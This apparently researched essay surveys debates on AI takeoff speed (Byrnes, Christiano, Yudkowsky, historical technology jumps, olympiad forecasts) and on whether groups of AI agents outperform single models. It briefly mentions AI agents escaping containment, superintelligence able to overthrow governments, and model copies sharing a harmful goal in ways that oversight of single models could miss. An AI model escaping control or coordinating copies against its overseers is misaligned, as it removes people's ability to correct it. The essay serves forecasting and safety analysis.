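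Byrnes has a reply that doesn't depend on that guess. He argues that progress can be gradual only if some obstacle allows impressive early results but prevents superintelligence for years, and he can't think of one. The commenter suggests efficiency, since the first systems might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. Byrnes expects researchers to find the missing tricks quickly in the 100,000 existing papers about the brain. Neither can point to a working system, so both are relying on intuition about an unknown algorithm.

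### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's side cites chimpanzees as a slightly worse version of human intelligence that was of almost no use. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two seem to have a similar design. Yet within a fairly short period of evolution, humans developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* calls this the usual evidence for discontinuous progress in AI. If intelligence works this way, AI might go from earning almost nothing at slightly below the human level to transforming the world with the next system.

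Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and an ape can survive and reproduce without being good at mathematics. AI developers select for useful reasoning directly, so he expects it to appear much earlier, in systems still well below the human level.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this answer, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Much of the argument concerns culture, meaning the ability to learn from others and pass that learning on. A commenter asks whether some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at this. If not, our ancestors crossed a real threshold, and larger neural networks might cross one too. If so, evolution may have missed the change for a long time because it wasn't selecting for culture. AI developers would be more likely to find such changes early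 because they constantly look for them.

Past scaling is a partial test of whether such a jump will happen. Tripling a model's size under the Chinchilla rule takes about nine times the compute, or roughly a year of growth in effective compute. Developers have scaled up by that much several times since GPT-2, and combined benchmark scores have risen fairly steadily. No jump like the one from chimpanzee to human has appeared so far, though one could still come.

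Culture also makes the evolutionary jump look less sudden. People with essentially modern brains lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so most of the difference in achievements built up after the biological change. Language models are trained on text that contains much of what people have learned since then and before, so they have less to gain than our ancestors did from becoming able to absorb culture. They might gain much more from learning to add to it without help, but the chimpanzee comparison doesn't show how suddenly that would happen.

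### Jumps in the history of technology

Other technologies provide more cases than evolution does. Researchers at AI Impacts collected possible jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one, they chose a measure of progress, gathered historical data and looked for discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. They used subjective judgement to decide which were robust.

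Only 14 of the 88 discontinuities found were both robust and equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind those 14 and what may have caused them.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
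| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | A missile has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | Physicists had found a surprising new class of materials |

Like the size of the *Great Eastern*, the missile's speed was predictable. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds, and any rocket with enough range was bound to beat the record by a wide margin.

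The survey partly supports Christiano. Jumps were most common in product features such as ship size, which are rarely a product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer where people put more effort into improving the measure.

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and still produced a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. But physicists had only recently discovered fission, and no long competition had used up the easy gains. Deep learning has had more than a decade of heavy investment. A discovery as new to AI as fission was to physics could still open up a new set of easy gains.

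The survey is hard to turn into a probability for AI. Large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year, which suggests a 1 percent chance over ten years. But these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress in the trends. If AI achieves in a decade what other technologies achieved in centuries, the 14 percent figure is probably the better guide.

The way AI Impacts chose its cases makes both figures too high, along with its finding that 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counted 12 big jumps among 50 technologies and assumed that a third of those jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests. It arrived at 4 in 50, or 8 percent, and described even this as possibly too high.

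Measuring jumps in years of progress also suits AI poorly. If a new method needed only Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 operations to match a language model trained with 10^26, the 5,000-fold saving would equal less than four years of progress. Yet a laboratory that ran the new method with 10^26 operations could have a decisive lead. A low rate of ten-year jumps is therefore decent evidence against a break on the scale of nuclear weapons, but weak evidence about a lead of three or four years in a field that moves this fast.

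Grace also found that jumps often came with a lasting change in the growth rate. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

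Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these questions at length in 2021 and looked for a near-term prediction they disagreed on. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard by solving five of the six problems.

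Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but the result should shift an observer's view only modestly. He had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who started with equal confidence in the two would now favour Yudkowsky at 67 percent. If AI had failed, the same person would have favoured Christiano only slightly, at about 52 percent.

Even that overstates what the result shows about jumps, because the question was how soon AI would win gold, not how suddenly. A specialised Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold a year earlier. Patel describes a similar climb in general-purpose models, from unreliable addition of four-digit numbers in 2023 to gold in 2025 and a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but the path to gold looked more like the one Christiano describes. Both men thought gold by 2025 was unlikely, so their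 forecasts are another case of people underestimating the pace of AI.

Christiano expects gradual change, but his view has never implied slow progress. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he said in November 2026 that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the next paradigm was 5 to 25 years away. Christiano may therefore expect superintelligence sooner than Byrnes, who expects a jump.

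In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, he and many colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They expected to see signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment or solving famous mathematical problems, and said that would be the time to panic. Aaronson thinks those signs have now appeared. This favours Christiano's prediction that weaker systems would have dramatic effects first, but it doesn't rule out a later jump from a different method.

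### If language models cannot reach AGI

Some sceptics agree with Byrnes that language models are the wrong route, but don't share his expectation of a sudden jump. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in May 2026, summarises two of their positions. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects the first AGI to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Both are claims about which method will work, and neither implies that AGI is far away.

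Progress since 2025 has made such claims harder to state. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes stopped using the word "plateau" for the future of language models. He noted that chess programs keep getting better at chess, and that language models may likewise keep improving without ever matching the brain in some respects. He admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess in advance. In December, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) still described the brain's learning algorithm as more powerful than language models. His revised position is more defensible but harder to test, because steady gains on benchmarks no longer count against it.

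Alexander replies to the sceptics that a new paradigm may arrive soon anyway. Using Lindy's Law, he estimates a 25 percent chance of one within three to five years, depending on how big an advance AGI requires. Many people who expect language models to reach AGI think that will take about as long.

The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between two advances. Alexander's own list of landmarks shows how wide a range of outcomes this allows. The list dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, to 1967, and the next landmark is modern deep learning in 2010. Applied in 1976, the rule would have implied a 50 percent chance of the next advance by 1985, 25 years before it arrived. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21 percent chance, so the result doesn't refute it, but a forecast that allows for both outcomes isn't very informative.

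A bigger problem is that the rule predicts only that the next advance will be important, and an important advance might not supply what language models lack. If half of all advances as important as the transformer would be enough for AGI, the chance of getting a sufficient one within three years falls from 25 percent to about 12 percent. If AGI needs two separate insights, the chance is even lower.

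Other considerations, including the growing number of researchers, suggest a shorter wait, so Alexander treats the rule's estimate as an upper bound. People can also be slow to recognise an important idea, so the next paradigm may already exist in a paper that few have read. The 25 percent figure is too rough to use as a forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that a new paradigm must be decades away.

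Alexander also disagrees with Byrnes about what a new paradigm would do. He says new methods have tended to become useful when an old one stopped turning compute into results efficiently. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where it had stopped, at about the same rate. The transformer and reasoning training are reasonable precedents, but they came from companies building on existing systems, while Byrnes expects his method to come from researchers working with toy models on the fringes of the field.

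### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known people arguing that today's models lack basic learning abilities. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030.

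Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel had once asked why models that knew so much never made discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. By late 2026, AI was doing this in mathematics and had produced hundreds of important results. He accepts Toby Ord's objection that we have very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and Patel thinks AI research needs them even less. A mathematician wants to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and it can find that out by experiment.

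He uses the transformer as an example. Researchers knew before 2017 that attention could help a network process long sequences in parallel, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field overlooked a very valuable combination of known ideas, which suggests that competing researchers don't find everything immediately. But two years is a fairly short delay, and AI systems that continuously test combinations might shorten it further.

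Patel still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that the missing learning abilities make models less productive, and that it is naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. But he no longer thinks models need those abilities before they can speed up AI research. This puts him at odds with Byrnes, who in 2025 expected language models to help find the next paradigm only as ordinary research tools, much like a search engine.

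The analogy with mathematics is weaker where experiments are slow or expensive. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing whether a training method works at full scale may take months and a large part of a company's chips. In Epoch AI's tests, models also did poorly at choosing research questions and interpreting results. AI's results in mathematics are good evidence that it will find many improvements that small experiments can confirm, but weaker evidence that it will find Byrnes's missing insight.

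People who have studied the question closely still disagree, though less than in 2008. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion will probably produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent. Both think even a 20 percent chance is high enough to need a serious plan.

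## How many systems together can outperform one

People have achieved most things in groups. No engineer, for example, could design and build an airliner alone. The group path depends on AI systems gaining from cooperation in a similar way, whereas the debate over a decisive jump is mostly about a single system that suddenly becomes much smarter.

### Measuring the group gain

The group gain is how much a group of agents outperforms its best single member when both get the same total compute. Suppose one agent solves 40 percent of a set of problems, and a group of ten such agents solves 60 percent using ten times the compute. If the single agent would solve 55 percent with ten times longer to reason, the group gain is only 5 percentage points, and the other 15 come from the extra compute. If the single agent would solve 65 percent, the group gain is negative.

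Unless total compute is held fixed, almost any group could outperform its members, and gains from ordinary scaling would look like gains from organisation. Speed also matters. Ten agents working in parallel may finish much sooner than one, and Genewein and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and the total number of tokens a group uses. A group that does no better than a single system with the same compute can still be worth running if the work is urgent.

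The line between a single system and a group is also unclear. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a conversation between several perspectives, which question and check one another. They attribute the models' advantage on hard problems to this pattern, because deliberately strengthening it changed how well the models reasoned. If they are right, one model reasoning at length already gets some of the benefits of a group, which leaves less for a real group to add.

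### Parallel search

The simplest way to use a group is to have every agent try the same problem and let a reliable checker pick out a correct answer. The checker might be a program that verifies proofs or a set of tests for software. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1 percent chance per try, 100 tries succeed about 63 percent of the time and 300 tries about 95 percent.

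The benefit of repeated tries depends heavily on how independent they are. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that agents have a 1 percent chance of solving each problem on each try, or that they always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the others. In the second case, 100 tries are no better than one. Real tasks are somewhere in between. For example, METR's GPT-5 agent always failed at about a third of the medium-length tasks it attempted.

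The checker also has to be very accurate. If it accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, 100 tries at a 1 percent success rate will produce, on average, one correct answer and one wrong answer that passes. A random pick from the accepted answers will then be wrong about half the time.

Parallel search by identical agents is faster than search by a single agent, but it gives no group gain in the strict sense. One agent could make the same 100 tries one after another and have the same 63 percent chance of success, or a better one if it learned from its failures.

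A group of agents can outperform a single agent using the same compute if the agents have different strengths. Suppose model A has a 2 percent chance per try of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance on the other half, while the reverse is true for model B. If A makes 100 tries at every problem, it will solve about 43 percent of them. If A and B make 50 tries each, they will solve about 64 percent for the same compute, a gain of about 20 percentage points.

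### Voting and shared mistakes

If no checker exists, a group can vote. The Condorcet jury theorem applies to yes-or-no questions. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group makes the majority less likely to be right. At 40 percent, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

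Shared mistakes greatly reduce the benefit. If every pair of voters has errors with correlation ρ, then n voters are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, 100 voters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to only about five. If each voter is 60 percent accurate, the majority's accuracy would therefore be closer to 68 percent than to 98 percent. The formula describes how much the average vote varies, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority.

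Language models share many of their mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Voting may therefore help least among the most accurate models.

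In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions in a multiple-choice test, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 voters were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right over 99 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a checker that could always pick out a correct answer would have helped far more than a vote. The 98.4 percent figure somewhat overstates what the models know, because one of 15 may choose the right answer by luck.

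Choosing more varied models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On WorldSense, they gave 3.2 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 4.6 for the other groups. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they left more questions unanswered. Leaving more questions unanswered is useful if a wrong answer is worse than none, but it isn't a large gain in ability.

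### Division of labour

Members of a group can also do different parts of a task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents producing a financial report. Agent A manages the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts revenue and other figures from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

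In this example, a developer could remove much of the group's advantage by giving one capable agent all the tools. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that the "specialists" in current systems are often the same general-purpose model with different instructions, so the gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation.

A group of real specialists can outperform a generalist if each is better at its part of the job. Suppose a job has four stages. A generalist that completes each stage correctly 80 percent of the time will get the whole job right 41 percent of the time. Four specialists with 95 percent accuracy would get it right 81 percent of the time, but they have to hand the work over three times. If one handover in five loses something essential, their success rate falls to 42 percent, almost the same as the generalist's.

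Specialists can also be cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose the frontier model costs $1 per task, a small model costs 1 cent, and the small model can handle 90 percent of the tasks. If each task goes to the cheapest model that can do it, the average cost is about 11 cents, and the same budget covers about nine times as many tasks. This saving depends on recognising the easy tasks in advance. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues start from this kind of simple routing and argue on theoretical grounds that networks of agents can be more efficient than a single model and generalise better.

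In human societies, specialisation also frees time for more specialisation. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant textbook. AI agents have a similar limit in their context. An agent that doesn't have to keep track of a project's budget and schedule has more context left for the project's hardest technical problem.

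### Knowledge that accumulates

A group can also build on what its members have already learned. Evans and colleagues use the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term "cultural ratchet" for how human knowledge grows across generations without each person reconstructing all of it. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, as part of an accounting system that could do more than the scribe could.

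Suppose it takes 100 hours to work out how an undocumented machine behaves, but only one hour to read good notes about it. Fifty agents that each start from nothing will spend 5,000 hours. If one agent writes notes and the others read them, the total is 149 hours plus the time to write the notes. Software tools, proofs and simulators can save effort in the same way.

A single agent with a good memory would also need to learn about the machine only once, so in this case sharing mainly removes a disadvantage of working in a group. The group has an advantage only when its members learn more than one agent could store and use. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If the notes are wrong, all 50 agents may make the same error, and a vote among them won't reveal it.

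### What copies have instead of diversity

According to Genewein and colleagues, human organisations seem to gain mainly from parallel work and from the diversity that comes with specialisation. Copies of one model can do plenty of work in parallel, but how much else they can gain from working together is an open question. Because they have the same training, they probably share many blind spots. Different instructions can make them look at different parts of a problem, but don't give them different knowledge. If the errors of 100 copies had a correlation of 0.8, their combined votes would be only about as informative as 1.2 independent votes.

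Copies have other advantages. It takes years to train a second surgeon, but a company can train one specialist agent and then run thousands of copies, each with everything the original remembers. It can also pause them when demand falls and restart them later with nothing lost. Copies could share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their parameters, whereas people have to explain or demonstrate most of what they know.

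AI systems can also exchange far more information than people can. If 10,000 agents each sent a manager 1,000 tokens an hour, the manager would have to read about 10 million tokens an hour, or roughly 100 novels. A human manager would need layers of staff to summarise the reports, but a fast enough AI system could read them all. Noticing the one report that contradicts the rest is harder, and greater bandwidth alone isn't enough to do it.

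Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one model may be less likely to pursue conflicting goals. That would remove some of the bargaining and supervision that human organisations need. But if the model has a harmful goal, all the copies may share it.

### What studies of human groups found

Human groups provide some evidence that organisation matters independently of who is in the group. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people a range of tasks to do in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor accounted for over 40 percent of the variation in scores, much as general intelligence does for individuals.

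The factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members and to that of its most intelligent member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and split speaking turns more evenly.

Later studies disagreed about whether the factor exists and what causes it. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported three studies in which individual intelligence explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups and equal turn-taking had no benefit. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and did find a general factor. How a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill did. Some of the 2021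 researchers had also worked on the original study, so the question isn't fully settled, but their combined sample is much larger than that of any single earlier study.

These studies compare groups with one another, not with their best members working for the same total number of hours, so even a strong factor wouldn't show that the group gain is positive. They do suggest that two groups of the same AI models might perform very differently depending on how they work together. Evans and colleagues note that researchers have studied team size, hierarchy and conflict in human groups for a century, but have applied almost none of that work to AI reasoning.

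### Central direction and markets

One way to organise agents is to let one of them make the plan, assign the work and combine the results. This keeps the plan consistent, but the whole project depends on one agent's judgement. The alternative is to let the agents organise themselves, for instance by trading.

The classic argument for markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out in 1945 that nobody has all the information needed to run an economy. Prices let people act on information they don't have. Suppose two hours on a computer chip are available, and three agents value an hour at $50, $20 and $5. At any price between $5 and $20, the first two agents will each buy an hour and the third will wait, even if none of them knows what the others are working on.

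*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes how AI agents could trade with each other. Two personal assistants might try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One could give way in return for a payment and use the money later for something its user wants more. A robot could also pay another robot that is already near a job to do it, and the second robot could pay for information about whether the offer was fair.

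An experimental system called Economy of Minds uses similar rules to coordinate AI agents on problems in areas such as mathematics and chip design. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute, and gradually specialise. Better rules can therefore improve a group without changing the underlying models, although the gains have to be large enough to justify the compute used for bidding.

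*Virtual Agent Economies* classifies agent markets by whether someone designed them and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect the current path to lead to a vast, unplanned market with few barriers separating it from the human economy. They warn that it could suffer something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading seems to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. Markets might also favour people with better agents, since these tend to negotiate better deals.

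AI weakens part of Hayek's argument, because a central system could collect and process far more information than a human planner. But conflicting interests remain a problem, since an agent that works for a supplier has good reason not to tell a customer's agent the lowest price it would accept. Central direction therefore seems more likely among agents with the same owner, and markets among agents with different owners. Genewein and colleagues also expect the best form to depend on the situation.

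### General intelligence spread across many agents

Eric Drexler set out an influential version of the group path in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services than from one all-purpose agent. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a document or testing a design. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the range of tasks could keep growing. Together, the services could do everything people want from a superintelligence without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own.

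Since 2019, general-purpose language models have taken over translation, summarising and many other tasks that once had their own systems. This counts against the idea that narrow services will usually beat general models. Companies still divide large jobs into limited tasks, but they increasingly give those tasks to copies of a general model.

*Distributional AGI Safety* builds on Drexler's work by proposing a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that might each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills, so that together they could do what a general intelligence does. The network could develop gradually as agents with new skills join, or suddenly when somebody introduces software that is better at matching agents with tasks. It might not need a central organiser if agents can find and hire one another, so Tomašev and colleagues think common communication standards may matter as much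 as better agents. The network could also include people, and would still count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks.

One proposed test for a patchwork AGI is whether it routinely solves tasks that no single member can solve, across a wide enough range of fields. This test doesn't hold compute fixed, so a network could pass it by using more compute, without any gain from working as a group. It is reasonable for judging what AI can do in the world, but not for measuring how much organisation contributes.

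The case for patchwork AGI has weakened somewhat as individual models have improved, because they have fewer gaps in their abilities for a network to fill. Tomašev and colleagues noted in 2025 that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, whereas the best reached 27 hours by November 2026. But the reasoning behind patchwork AGI also applies at higher levels of ability, and a network of AGI-level agents might reach superintelligence before any one of them does.

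Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. They point out that major transitions in the history of life, such as the appearance of multicellular organisms and human culture, were highly social. They also argue that models coordinated by good software can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their description of an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude", since it temporarily combines models, memories and tools.

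GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 partly supports this, since it depended on the software around the model. But that software improved one model's memory, so the score isn't evidence that a group of models does better than one.

A more basic weakness of the historical argument is that people couldn't enlarge their own brains, so working together was almost the only way to become more capable. AI developers can both enlarge a model and run more copies of it. Evans and colleagues call the idea of a single, self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong", but the history of human cooperation doesn't justify that much confidence.

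### When a group counts as an agent

A group can be very capable without having goals of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit propose a test for when a group counts as an agent. It must have something that works like beliefs and goals, and be able to act on them. A company with a strategy can pass this test, but a market usually can't, because prices may coordinate millions of people without the market having any goal.

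List and Pettit also explain how a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three agents run a company that will launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| Agent | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each agent's own views are consistent. Most of the agents think the product is safe, and most think it is profitable, yet most oppose the launch. To act consistently, the company needs a rule that sometimes overrides the majority on a question. For example, if it settles the two factual questions by vote and then follows its policy, it will launch a product that two of its three agents voted against.

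Checking each agent separately may not reveal what the group will do. *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency* (Variengien, 2026) suggests treating coordinated AI instances as an organisation when asking what they value, how much power they have or who could make a deal with them. Examining a model's parameters isn't enough to answer these questions, since the same model might work for two competing groups.

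### Coordination thresholds

AI systems might get steadily better at coordinating, with little visible effect until they pass some threshold. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation depends on such thresholds as well as on the skills of individual agents. They think tests of single agents leave out much of what matters, because businesses compete as organisations.

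In a note about the essay, Imas describes two thresholds, one for competence at individual skills such as coding and one for the ability to work together. The economy would look different if AI passed only the first than if it passed only the second, and superintelligence requires both. This distinction could help explain why the wider economy has changed so little even though agents have improved rapidly. Most benchmarks don't yet measure coordination, so the most important improvement could go largely unnoticed.

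Groups of AI systems could have a threshold like the one on long tasks, where a single wrong step ruins the result. If a project needs 200 handovers between agents to succeed, raising the reliability of each handover from 99 to 99.9 percent increases the project's chance of success from 13 to 82 percent. A modest improvement in coordination could therefore turn a company run by AI from a bad investment into a good one.

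The size of companies might then change too. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a company grows until organising one more activity internally costs more than buying it from somebody else. Imas expects sufficiently capable AI to overcome this limit and allow much larger companies. But agents could make it cheaper to find suppliers and negotiate contracts, which would help small companies. The effect on company size depends on whether the cost of organising work internally falls faster than the cost of buying it from others.

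The economy as a whole may also change more smoothly than any one project. If each handover were 95 percent reliable, a job with ten handovers would succeed only about 60 percent of the time, so small jobs would become practical long before large ones. Agents that check each other's work could also catch many mistakes before they ruined a project. An abrupt change is more likely if many valuable activities require about the same level of coordination.

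Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure. Wages might therefore give some warning, even if companies eventually change very suddenly.

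## What experiments with agent groups show

Experiments with groups of AI agents have had mixed results. One of the most careful comparisons, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), found that using a group instead of a single agent raised scores by up to 81 percent on one test and lowered them by up to 70 percent on another. Averaged over all six tests, the effect was close to zero.

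### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of group, giving each the same instructions, tools and total number of tokens. The comparison comes close to measuring the group gain directly. In an independent group, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers. In a centralised group, one agent hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised group, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid group has a coordinator, but the other agents can also talk to each other. The researchers tried these designs with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations of model, design and test.

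| Test | Single agent's score | Best group's score | Relative change across the four designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
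| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The finance and Minecraft tests are about equally complex by the researchers' measure, but groups did well on finance and badly on Minecraft because only the finance work splits into parts. To judge a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these things in turn, and in the examples Kim and colleagues examined, it ran out of budget before it had looked at enough.

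Making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and craft the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. The group still used tokens on reports and instructions.

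Groups also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. At that point there is less left to gain, but coordination takes as much work as before. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test on the two software benchmarks. It failed on Workbench, where groups that debated did slightly better than a single agent that already scored 63 percent. The effect also lost statistical significance when Kim and colleagues accounted for similarities between results from the same test. The rule is therefore only a reasonable rule of thumb for deciding whether to try a group.

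The same caution applies to their formula for predicting scores. With 20 parameters, it explains about 37 percent of the variation in new data, while a formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent. The full formula is more useful for choosing a design, since it picked the best one in 87 percent of the cases the researchers had held back.

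Groups of agents working independently did worst overall, with an average success rate of 37 percent, compared with 47 percent for a single agent. The program that combined their answers did no checking or voting, so every mistake stayed in the final answer. The result therefore isn't evidence against parallel search with a reliable checker.

Earlier work was more optimistic. In 2024, Qian and colleagues proposed a scaling law for collaboration, in which performance rises slowly as the first agents are added, then quickly, then levels off. According to Kim and colleagues, later research found no such universal pattern. Much of the early evidence also came from tests that a model answers in one go, such as writing a short function, where extra agents can outvote one that makes a mistake. On longer tasks, agents act on what they have seen so far, and their understanding of the situation diverges.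 Kim and colleagues cite a finding that the agents' understanding overlapped by only 34 percent after ten interactions.

### What it costs to coordinate

A single agent in these experiments took about 7 turns of reasoning and response per task, while centralised groups took 28 and hybrid groups 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T in a group of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

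By this formula, six agents need about 69 turns and ten need about 157. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, so a single agent had about 670 tokens per turn. Ten agents would have about 31, enough for one or two sentences. The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too few tokens to reason with. But this conclusion depends on a budget of only a few thousand tokens. With a budget of 10 million, ten agents would have over 60,000 tokens per turn.

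Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. Such a group can still use more tokens in total than a single agent. If each of eight agents uses 60 percent of the tokens that one agent would use alone, the group uses 4.8 times as many.

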